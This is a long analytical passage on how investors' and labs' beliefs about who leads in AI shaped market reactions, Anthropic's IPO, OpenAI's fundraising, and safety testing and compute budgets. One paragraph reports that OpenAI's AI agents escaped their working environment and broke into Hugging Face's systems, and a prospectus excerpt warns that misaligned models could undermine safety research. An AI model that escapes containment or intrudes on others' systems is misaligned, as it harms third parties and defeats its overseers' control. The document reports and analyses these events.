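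The method works badly when news about one company also moves its rivals, as news about who leads in AI usually does. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) gives the example of bad news about the chipmaker Intel that lifts its competitor AMD. An industry index that includes AMD is then higher than it would otherwise be, which makes Intel's expected return too high and overstates Intel's loss.

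### DeepSeek, Kimi and the price of chips

The largest market reaction to an AI model followed DeepSeek's release of R1, a reasoning model, on January 20, 2025. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science, at about one twenty-seventh of o1-preview's price. On January 27, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost about $589 billion in market value. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls this the largest one-day loss in stock-market history.

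Nvidia's shares fell 17.0% while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 1.5%. If Nvidia normally moves twice as much as the index, its abnormal return, the part that the market's movement doesn't explain, was about −14%. But Nvidia made up roughly a fifteenth of the index by value, so its own fall accounts for about 1.1 percentage points of the index's decline. The rest of the market fell about 0.4%, which makes the abnormal return closer to −16%.

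The delay is evidence that beliefs matter. Anyone could download R1 or look up its scores on January 20, and the model didn't change in the following week, but more people heard of it. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) reports that by January 27 DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US app chart. Investors did learn some new facts that week, including how popular the app was and what outside analysts thought of the model, so the delay doesn't completely isolate the effect of belief.

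The belief that moved Nvidia's share price was mostly about cost, though. DeepSeek had put the computing cost of training R1's base model at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research, and investors concluded that leading labs would need fewer chips, but they were wrong about demand. Taboga finds that Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026, and that usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, had grown about a hundredfold by July. The four largest American labs' share of that usage fell from 64% to 23%, but usage of their closed models grew nearly 40-fold.

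Taboga compares the DeepSeek episode with the release of Kimi K3, which was near the frontier but not especially cheap:

| | DeepSeek R1 (January 24–27, 2025) | Kimi K3 (July 15–17, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Zhipu AI | no data | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| Futures on Anthropic's value | no data | −1.8% |
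| Futures on OpenAI's value | no data | −5.0% |

The K3 column bears more directly on leadership. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, had the highest-scoring open-weight model until Moonshot overtook it. Zhipu then lost more than a third of its market value in about two days. Alibaba, which also makes good open-weight models but earns most of its money elsewhere, lost 0.7%. Investors seem to mark down a company for losing its lead mainly when it has little other business.

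Taboga avoids calling these figures causal effects. Companies were reporting earnings during both periods. In July 2026, investors were also revaluing chipmakers, and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again. The futures on Anthropic and OpenAI traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, perhaps with few buyers and sellers, so the difference between 1.8% and 5.0% may mean very little. K3 was also a real advance, so even a measurement without these problems would mix the effect of losing the lead with the effect of seeming to lose it.

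The evidence from the contest between Google and OpenAI in late 2025 is less clear. Google's shares fell on the day OpenAI released GPT-5.2. But AI shares in general fell that day, and AllMind AI's *Google Stock Dips Amid OpenAI Model Upgrade In Leadership Battle* reports that market watchers also blamed earnings at Oracle, which sells computing power to OpenAI. No one can say with confidence how much of Google's fall the release caused.

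### Studies of many releases

Averaging over many releases removes some of this noise, because wars and earnings reports don't follow the labs' schedules. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, examined 29 releases from five frontier developers and 36 from others. They measured listed companies' exposure to AI by how closely their share prices had followed growth in AI use. In the five trading days after a frontier release, shares in the most exposed fifth of companies returned 1.7% more than shares in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for other known influences on returns reduced the gap to 0.9%, which was only weakly significant. The response to releases from other developers was smaller.

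Part of the gain came before the release date, perhaps because of leaks or because investors expected the launch. Borri and colleagues found that more than half of the exposed companies' usual weekly advantage remained when they left out the weeks with frontier releases.

Bond investors appear to care even less about who is first. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) studied 47 model releases. Long-term American bond yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around the release of a typical closed model and rose by about as much around that of a typical open-weight one. Neither a model's LMArena score nor its distance from the best model of the day made a clear difference, though with so few releases the study could have missed a modest effect.

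Terada (2025), in *Do OpenAI's Activities Affect Big Tech?*, found that the launch of ChatGPT had no statistically significant effect on the shares of Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Amazon or Microsoft. Alphabet's shares fell over the Bard advertisement ten weeks after the launch. A short event study would miss the effect of the most important AI launch so far, because investors took time to see what ChatGPT meant for Google.

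These studies measure how a release affects chipmakers, big technology companies and bonds. They can't show whether taking the lead raises a frontier lab's own valuation, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares during the periods studied. The best evidence for those two companies comes from what happened in 2026.

### Anthropic overtakes OpenAI

OpenAI began the year ahead in the competition for capital. In March it raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion (Fortune, 2026), selling about 14% of the company. By June investors' preferences had changed. Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $47 billion in May, and Fortune reported that buyers of privately traded shares were less keen on OpenAI's. By then, both companies had filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange.

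Listing first was an advantage, because the first company to list can collect money that investors might have put into the second, and investors use its price to value the next. Altman took OpenAI out of the race to list first in September, when he said it wouldn't list in 2026. The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round* reported early talks about a private round at $1.2 trillion or more instead. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*, reported that OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion.

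OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more, but too few investors were interested, so it lowered its aim to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* that the company had received $11 billion by November 6. It was still looking for the rest on December 1. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) puts OpenAI's IPO in the first half of 2027.

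Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26 and listed on November 19. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising a record $81.3 billion for about 5.4% of the company. The shares opened at $111.50, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) gives the day's high as $114.99. They closed at $97.17, 17% above the sale price, on a day when the wider market fell by more than 2%.

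Reports disagree about whether the IPO was a triumph. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* (2026) notes that $83 a share was above the expected price range, whereas Pejic notes that people had once expected a valuation of $2 trillion, not $1.5 trillion. Deutscher had reported two weeks earlier that several of Anthropic's own investors thought even $1.5 trillion was unrealistic.

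Reports also differ on what Anthropic was worth at the close. Gulf News put it at $1.75 trillion, while Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, put it at $1.3 trillion. Dividing by the share price gives about 18 billion shares for the first figure and 13.4 billion for the second. The larger count includes employees' stock options and restricted shares, which the smaller one probably leaves out.

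The choice of share count can decide which company seems to lead. In late November Anthropic's shares fell to about $82. The company was then worth about $1.5 trillion by the larger count, well above OpenAI's $1.25 trillion, but only $1.1 trillion by the smaller one. Private valuations normally include options, so the larger count is the fairer comparison. Parekh may have used the smaller one when he valued the two companies equally, at about $1.2 trillion.

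### Did the money follow models or revenue?

Setting the year's events side by side helps to show what investors were responding to:

| 2026 | Models | Revenue | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | OpenAI releases GPT-5.4 | OpenAI's growth is slow in the first half of the year | OpenAI raises $122 billion at $852 billion |
| May and June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic reaches $47 billion a year | Private buyers favour Anthropic |
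| September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra and claims the lead | OpenAI cuts its stated annual revenue to $50 billion | OpenAI seeks $30 billion and finds too little demand |
| October | Claude Opus 5.5 leads Astra by one point | Anthropic reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, OpenAI $10 billion | Anthropic publishes its prospectus |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by three points | OpenAI says growth picked up after June | Anthropic lists at $1.5 trillion, OpenAI raises $11 billion at $1.25 trillion |

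OpenAI's fundraising in September suggests that investors don't simply pay for the best model. Demand was weak even though OpenAI had just launched Astra, which was at worst almost level with Anthropic's best model. Investors quoted in the Financial Times complained about unclear accounts and how fast OpenAI spends, according to *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026). OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was $13.5 billion, including share-based pay, compared with $567 million at Anthropic.

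Anthropic's autumn is also hard to explain by rankings alone. Claude Opus 5 led Artificial Analysis' index in August, but Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz thought disappointing for the company. He blamed a rough patch in its models' practical quality, noting that users disliked several Opus releases and that Astra was impressive. Prediction markets marked Anthropic down by only about 4% on the revenue news, and three weeks later it completed the largest IPO ever.

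Revenue and losses seem to explain investment better than the latest ranking does, but they depend partly on the models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said growth picked up after the company launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and the figures support him. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose 77% in the year to September. Pejic puts its recent growth at about 50% a quarter, which implies total growth of only about 18% over the previous nine months. Customers responded to a better model within months, and investors then looked at the resulting revenue growth.

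In September OpenAI told investors that its annualized revenue was $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month before. This changed investors' beliefs about the company, even though its models were just as good and its customers were paying the same amount. Landymore writes that investors haven't forgotten it. But as in the Llama 4 episode, the correction also made people trust the company less, and an investor who stayed away may have doubted OpenAI's numbers more than its competitive position.

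Valuations also reflect beliefs about AI as a whole. OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation is 47% higher than its March valuation, even though investors thought it had fallen behind Anthropic. OpenAI was also more expensive relative to revenue. If annual revenue is estimated as four times third-quarter revenue, buyers in Anthropic's IPO paid about $22 per dollar of revenue, while OpenAI was asking for about $31. At Anthropic's multiple, OpenAI would be worth roughly $880 billion, hardly more than in March. Its difficulty in December may therefore reflect investors' reluctance to pay a premium for a company that has to catch up more than a belief that it has lost.

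Pejic thinks OpenAI is in a "down-round trap", a down round being a sale of shares at a lower valuation than the last one. He expects any listing to value the company well below $1.25 trillion, which would raise less cash and make it less appealing to investors. He concludes that the contest is now "a two-horse race" between Anthropic and Google, a phrase Parekh had earlier used about Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's newest model was second on the main index when Anthropic listed, but Pejic is ranking the labs by access to capital. The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026) quotes a milder view from the Financial Times, that OpenAI and Anthropic "only recently traded places" and it is too soon to write OpenAI off. One investor in both companies told the paper that the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO was OpenAI. The whole industry was also out of favour by then,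 because the midterm elections had made tighter regulation more likely, so some of OpenAI's trouble was unrelated to Anthropic.

Now that Anthropic is publicly listed, its share price is a daily measure of what investors believe. The price rose from about $82 to more than $110 in the week to December 1, adding about $500 billion to the company's value by the larger share count. Pejic attributes the rise partly to news that Anthropic's models might have broken some encryption standards. That news gave customers nothing new to buy, so the rise could reflect investors paying for an unreleased lead. But Anthropic also joined a major MSCI share index that week, and funds that track the index have to buy its shares whatever they think of the company. Anthropic also announced a delay to its next training run on November 30.

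### What Anthropic told its new shareholders

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States has to describe the risks in a prospectus, and shareholders can sue if it leaves out something important. Companies therefore have little reason to omit a warning, and most include a great many. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of them in a filing of roughly 300. They include the usual warnings about competition and an admission that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

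Companies routinely warn investors that they could lose to competitors, but Anthropic also identifies what it thinks the lead depends on. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core plan is to "close the loop", meaning to have its AI do the research that produces the next AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. This situation is close to the game-theoretic race with a finishing line, where labs have the strongest reason to cut corners. The warning also gives investors a reason to care about internal models, which they can't inspect.

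Anthropic also warns shareholders that this plan for staying ahead could make its models harder to check, which would add to the risk the company was founded to reduce. According to the filing, as quoted by Nolan, the models write "a large and growing share" of the company's code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. Misaligned models could undermine that work, and Anthropic's ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline".

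Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) opens by explaining that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people affected by its conduct and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors can cite that duty if they hold back a product for more testing, even if the delay costs shareholders money. Mowshowitz thinks the document still plays down how much Anthropic would give up for safety, so that Anthropic sounds like a normal company, and says Anthropic won't slow frontier AI development alone.

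Shareholders who dislike such a delay can do little about it directly. A trust with no financial stake elects most of the board, and the founders control 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. But shareholders can sell their shares. If the share price falls, Anthropic has to sell more shares to raise the same amount, and the stock it pays its staff is worth less. Investors' beliefs about who leads therefore still affect managers through the share price.

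### Why commitments raise the cost of seeming behind

Labs commit to buying computing power years ahead, before they have built the models or won the customers that will use it. Anthropic's commitments of about $800 billion equal nearly 12 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. According to The Information, OpenAI's commitments were more than $665 billion in July, which equals almost 17 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Both companies are betting that revenue will keep growing very fast, which depends on customers continuing to choose their models over competitors'.

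Suppose a lab has $60 billion of revenue a year, owes $40 billion for computing under a fixed contract and spends $10 billion on everything else, for a profit of $10 billion. Then a rival tops the rankings, and a fifth of the lab's business moves to the rival. Revenue falls to $48 billion. If the lab could also cut its computing bill by a fifth, it would still make a profit of $6 billion. Because the contract is fixed, it loses $2 billion and has to ask investors for money just when they think it is falling behind.

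OpenAI is closest to this position. At the third-quarter rate, a $20 billion round covers its operating losses for about four and a half months. The money would last longer in practice, because share-based pay uses no cash and OpenAI still has the large sum it raised in March to draw on. But a company that depends on regular funding rounds has to keep convincing investors that it is winning. Altman's worry about paying for his deals if ChatGPT lost popularity was already part of OpenAI's code red in December 2025.

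Fixed bills also change what a month of extra testing costs. In the example, the lab owes $3.3 billion for that month's computing whether or not it launches. Most of that isn't wasted, because the same chips can keep serving the old model. The direct cost of the delay is only the extra revenue the new model would have earned. But the delay can cost much more if customers and investors take it as a sign that the lab has fallen behind.

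## What happens to safety testing and safety budgets

A lab that fears a rival can cut safety work, such as a month of extra testing, without telling anyone. To see whether labs do this, an outsider would need monthly data on the time, money, staff and computing power each lab gives to safety, but the labs publish only scattered figures.

### What labs disclose

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed publishing how labs divide their computing power and gave a snapshot of Anthropic's own division. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development from July 13 to 20. AI-driven research, which may overlap with safety work, took about 12%.

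The 6% excludes the computing power used to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 about evenly between research and serving customers. If Anthropic's split is similar, safety gets about 3% of the total. The week may also have been unusual, since it ended four days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5. If Anthropic counts pre-launch testing as safety work, the figure could be lower in weeks further from a launch.

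OpenAI has published a much larger number, but it measures only the computing used for new safety monitoring. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported in August that the company had begun this monitoring. At 20%, OpenAI uses an extra $20 of computing for every $100 of the work the monitoring applies to. The number excludes OpenAI's other safety research, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI spends three times as much on safety as Anthropic does.

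Staff numbers are even scarcer. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine developers, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute asked companies roughly how many technical staff worked mainly on safety. Five companies answered the survey, but only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". OpenAI and Anthropic listed their teams without giving their sizes. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) made what she called a rough estimate that the industry's safety staff might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. Any such count depends on whether it includes engineers who build safeguards as part of another job.

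Testing times can be hard to compare because labs may start counting at different points. One lab may count from the first early version of a model, and another from the day its testers received the final version. The tested model may also differ slightly from the one customers get. Google DeepMind told the institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the last round of safety evaluations.

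The index grades safety practices, but none of its 37 indicators measures money, staff or computing power. In July 2026 its seven reviewers gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The three companies with the best models had the best safety grades, which is consistent with the theory that a lead lets a company be more cautious. The pattern could also arise because big companies have the resources to write more policies and answer more surveys.

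Labs could also improve their figures by relabelling work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to separate research that makes models stronger from other work. They decided that the boundary was too fuzzy to measure perfectly, and that it was better to count some harmless work as capabilities research than to miss real capabilities research. A company that wants to report a high safety share has the opposite incentive, to count capabilities research as safety work.

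### GPT-4o

The best-documented case of rushed testing is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's developer conference. OpenAI had recently adopted a protocol for testing whether its models could help cause a catastrophe, for example by teaching someone to build a biological weapon. GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to use the protocol.

Three people told the Washington Post that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to speed through the testing protocol to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began, and testers squeezed the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees.

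An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", although the launch had been stressful. She said OpenAI had tested the model extensively and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. A representative of the evaluation team said a week had been enough, but admitted the timing was "squeezed" and this was "not the best way to do it". OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

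The representative also described how the team prepared. For a few weeks before the launch, it rehearsed so that it could start testing as soon as it received the model. It booked human evaluators in several cities for hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April it agreed with chief technology officer Mira Murati and other leaders that, if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

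The fallback plan counts in OpenAI's favour, because the company could have met its date without releasing a model that had failed. But it also suggests that managers were firmly committed to the date, since they prepared to swap the model rather than postpone the launch. The employees who complained expected GPT-4o to pass. They objected that OpenAI had fitted the testing around the launch, when the results were supposed to decide whether to launch at all. OpenAI was short of time rather than money, since it could easily afford the evaluators.

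The Post's story doesn't explain why OpenAI chose May 13. The claim that Google was the reason comes from lawsuits. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI and Altman. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported their allegation that Altman moved up the deadline to compete with Google and that this made proper safety testing impossible.

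The family's *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, that Altman moved the launch to May 13 after learning that Google would present its new Gemini model on May 14, and that he personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time to look for ways the model could be misused. Another family's lawsuit, the *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), alleges that Altman acted "fearing OpenAI was falling behind".

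These are allegations, and the Raine complaint gives no source for the earlier schedule or for what Altman knew about Google's plans. It also overstates some of the public evidence. It says OpenAI compressed months of planned evaluation into a week, but the Post reported only the week, not how long OpenAI had planned to take. It quotes William Saunders, a former research engineer, on "rushed and not very solid" safety work as if he were describing this launch, but he had left in February. His remark is evidence that OpenAI had rushed earlier products too, and therefore that Google's event wasn't the only cause of rushed testing.

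The evidence so far shows that a fixed launch date shortened GPT-4o's testing, and that the date was one day before a major Google event. It doesn't yet show that a belief about Google led OpenAI to choose that date. Altman could also have wanted to upstage Google without thinking that OpenAI was behind. If the lawsuits produce a dated launch plan and messages about Google, GPT-4o could become one of the best examples of a belief about a rival reducing safety work.

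More testing time might not have fixed the central problem in the Raine case. The complaint cites OpenAI's later documentation, in which GPT-4o scored perfectly on handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked a single question. When OpenAI later tested it with longer conversations, the score fell to 73.5%. Another month of single-question tests would presumably have produced the same perfect score. A longer schedule might have given someone time to think of testing longer conversations, but the number of days spent testing doesn't measure the quality of the tests.

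### From six months to a few days

OpenAI's promise of more time doesn't seem to have lasted. On April 11, 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI now gave its testers days where it had once given them months, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, released in 2023. The eight people who spoke to the Financial Times described shorter deadlines, fewer resources and less thorough testing, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One current tester called the change "reckless".

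OpenAI said its testing had become more efficient. This is partly plausible, because software can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. But doing six months' work in a week means working 26 times as fast, and some tests depend on people who can't speed up that much. Human uplift trials, for instance, measure whether volunteers do better at a dangerous task with the model's help. Efficiency also doesn't explain why the sources thought the testing was less thorough.

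GPT-4 may be an unfair comparison. It was a bigger step into the unknown than most later models, and its six-month test period began around September 2022, before ChatGPT had alarmed OpenAI's rivals. The long testing could therefore reflect a lack of close competition, the model's unfamiliarity, or both.

City AM describes OpenAI as racing "to stay ahead" of Google, Meta and xAI. A company in that position fears losing a lead it believes it still has. Google was also criticized that month for publishing safety information late, even though its Gemini 2.5 Pro was then first in the LMArena ranking. It had released the model without a model card, the document that describes a model and the results of its safety tests. Fortune (2025) reported that Google promised on April 2 to publish one but still hadn't a week later. Google said it had tested the model before release, so it failed to publish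 the card but did not necessarily fail to test. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had also published the safety document for its Deep Research model weeks after launch.

### The 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". It disbanded the team less than a year later.

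Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to about six people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI gave it far less in quarterly budgets, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budget meetings. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Murati was among those involved in the decisions. OpenAI didn't comment.

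The promise was also vague. One of the sources said nobody ever told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the final year. These readings would have given the team very different amounts, and all of them would have shrunk in relation to OpenAI's total computing power, because the 20% applied only to what the company had secured by July 2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip) in 2023 to 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. If the 2023 estimate is roughly what OpenAI had secured, the pledge works out like this:

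| Reading of the pledge | H100 equivalents | Share of 2024 capacity | Share of 2025 capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in every year | 20,600 | 5.3% | 1.2% |
| 5% in every year | 5,150 | 1.3% | 0.3% |

"Secured" might also have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would raise all these figures. Even so, OpenAI could have kept its promise in full while giving the team only a percent or two of its computing power by 2025.

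Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His comment seems to describe commercial pressure, and Kahn's sources also described office politics. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement. Five sources said the team's problems with computing power then got worse without the only person who had enough influence to argue for its share. Another said the problems had existed from the start. Nobody in Kahn's account attributes the refusals to news about a particular rival.

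OpenAI later closed another safety team, its AGI Readiness Team. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as a person at most tasks.) A former employee named Campbell testified in court that she learned of the plan at the end of 2024, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. She thought OpenAI would find it difficult to achieve its mission without this kind of work.

### Cuts and increases in 2026

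By 2026 labs were also rewriting the promises meant to protect safety work from competition. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to danger limits. Some now make a pause conditional on what their competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) observed that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had built a lasting replacement.

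The new conditions make a lab's safety policy depend partly on its beliefs about its rivals, though they don't prove that anyone has spent less on safety. If a lab will stop only when its competitors are equally careful or far behind, its managers have to guess what those competitors are hiding before they know whether their own promise applies. An exaggerated fear of a rival could then lead the lab to skip a pause that its promise would otherwise require.

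OpenAI, however, spent more on safety while many outsiders thought it was behind. In the summer of 2026, its AI agents escaped from the environment where they were supposed to work and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some frontier training and added monitoring with a 20% overhead. Anthropic, which saw no need to pause, had the top model on Artificial Analysis' index at the time, and private investors preferred its shares.

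The accident probably explains the episode better than OpenAI's position in the race does. OpenAI may not have felt behind, since it launched GPT-6 Astra a few weeks later and had an even stronger model in-house. Still, the episode counts against any simple rule that labs cut safety when they appear to be losing, because a bad enough scare can outweigh competitive pressure, at least for a while.

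### What a bigger safety budget would cost

Some proposals would have labs spend far more on safety. In the LessWrong post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) asks labs to give a quarter of their computing power to safety once models score 205 on Epoch AI's index. The best public models scored about 174 in November. The 25% figure is based on nuclear power stations, where safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of the capital cost. ptd thinks 25% is too little but hopes it would set a precedent.

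Raising safety's share of research computing power to 25% would be a large change for a lab like Anthropic. Suppose the lab splits its computing power equally between research and serving customers, and safety gets 6% of the research half. To reach 25%, the lab would have to give safety about a fifth of the computing power it uses for capabilities research, or about a quarter of what it uses to serve customers.

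A lab can take computing power for safety research from customers or from capabilities research, and each choice puts a different kind of lead at risk. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customers, with a regulator limiting how much customers can lose. Taking power from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. Taking it from capabilities research delays them, which gives safety researchers more time to learn but makes customers wait for better models. Which choice is better depends on how much customers gain when the lab completes its frontier research. If they gain a lot, the lab should take power only from customers to avoid the delay.

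In Gan's baseline case, taking computing power from customers, mostly near the start, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. In both cases, the accumulated hazard drops by about half, and the best policy Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than one more percentage point.

This suggests that a lab could do much more for safety without letting a rival overtake its research. But the model doesn't include a rival. A real lab that limited its customers' usage would lose some of them, and its revenue would look worse to investors, who responded more to revenue than to rankings in 2026. A lab that fears losing the technical lead should therefore prefer to take resources for safety from customers, while one that fears looking like it is losing should prefer to take them from research. A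 lab that fears both will be tempted to leave safety at 6%.

### The race to the top

Amodei thinks competition can also raise safety standards, which he calls a "race to the top". In his view, one company shows that a careful practice is workable, and market pressure then pushes the others to adopt it. He doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei describes several ways this can happen. Other companies can use safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and its public analyses of risk help outsiders oversee the industry. He describes recruitment in the most detail. New staff explain to the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and he says rivals' interest in a practice grows "almost without fail" after a few recruits have mentioned it. He says something similar sometimes happens with customers and the media.

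As Amodei says, recruitment should work best for the leading company, because more people want to work there and its rivals have more reason to ask why. He thinks it still works somewhat for a company that is behind. But recruits also help explain why, as he concedes, a leader speeds up the whole field. A researcher who joins Anthropic because of its safety policies may spend the next year making Claude more capable. Rivals may then copy those policies but also work faster to catch up.

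The main source for all this is Amodei, who has an obvious interest in believing it. A rival may also be interested in a practice without adopting it. The best-known possible case of copying is the safety framework, a document in which a lab says which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all have them now. But OpenAI announced a preparedness team in October 2023, probably too soon for the idea to have been a response to Anthropic's framework. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies promised governments that they would write such frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute notes that the latest updates came as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. Some imitation is likely, but regulation could explain much of the spread.

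A newer practice may spread the same way. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. A White House accord has since called for similar steps across the industry. If other labs now admit evaluators, Anthropic may deserve credit for setting the example, but they will have been responding to the government as well as to recruits.

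A more basic weakness in the idea is that recruits and customers can reward only what they can see, such as a published framework. They can't easily see whether testers had one week or six. A lab can therefore compete to look responsible while cutting safety work that outsiders won't notice. The 2026 index fits this worry, because its reviewers found fuller frameworks that sometimes lacked measurable limits, independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a launch.

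Amodei says that Anthropic has always put a "substantial fraction" of its efforts into studying, addressing and publicising AI's risks. People can disagree about whether 6% of research computing is substantial, but much safety work depends more on people than on chips, so the share of staff working on safety could be higher. By publishing the figure, Anthropic has made possible a fair test of Amodei's claim about a race to the top. If he is right, other leading labs should soon publish their own figures, and the shares should rise.

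Some of Anthropic's own researchers doubt that the race is raising safety standards. Jacob Coxon left the company in September 2026, writing that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported the post). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger. Hubinger thought the company was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. The index is also a problem for Amodei's argument, because Anthropic had the highest grade of any company yet was one of the four that had weakened their promises to pause. Amodei says a leading company pulls others along with more force, and that should also apply when it lowers a standard.

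### Fear of falling behind, or competition in general?

The evidence that competition reduces safety testing is fairly good. OpenAI staff described rushed work on several occasions, and the company's safety team admitted that the GPT-4o schedule was bad. There is much weaker evidence that beliefs about which lab leads caused any particular cut. For GPT-4o, that evidence is largely suggestive timing and unproven allegations. Accounts of shorter testing in 2025 describe constant pressure to release models, which would exist even if everyone knew how good every model was.

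A leading lab also has reasons to hurry, since it has customers to keep and investors to satisfy and may expect to lose its advantage within weeks. The simplest game-theoretic models predict that a lab with a bigger lead will take more care over safety, but they assume that it can slow down once it is far enough ahead. In 2025, OpenAI evidently didn't think it was far enough ahead to slow down.

A better test would need regular figures like the one Anthropic published for a single week in July. A researcher could then check whether a lab's safety share fell in the weeks after a rival announced a result from an unreleased model, which would suggest that the belief that the rival was ahead mattered. If the share fell only after rivals released products, lost revenue would be a likelier cause. The researcher would also need figures for testing time, because a lab can launch a model a month early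 without cutting its safety budget.

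## When a safety warning tells rivals that a lab is ahead

Safety testing can also change what rivals believe about a lab. Suppose a lab finds that its unreleased model can break into computer systems that no earlier model could. If it publishes a warning, the people who maintain those systems can repair them before anyone attacks. But rivals will also learn from the warning that the lab has such a model, and they may speed up in response.

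Rivals can infer that a lab has made progress even from a warning with no technical details or test scores, because dangerous abilities appear more often in stronger models. A private warning would reach fewer rivals, but it would also reach fewer defenders, who include the thousands of companies and volunteers that maintain the software most of the world relies on.

### Claude Mythos Preview

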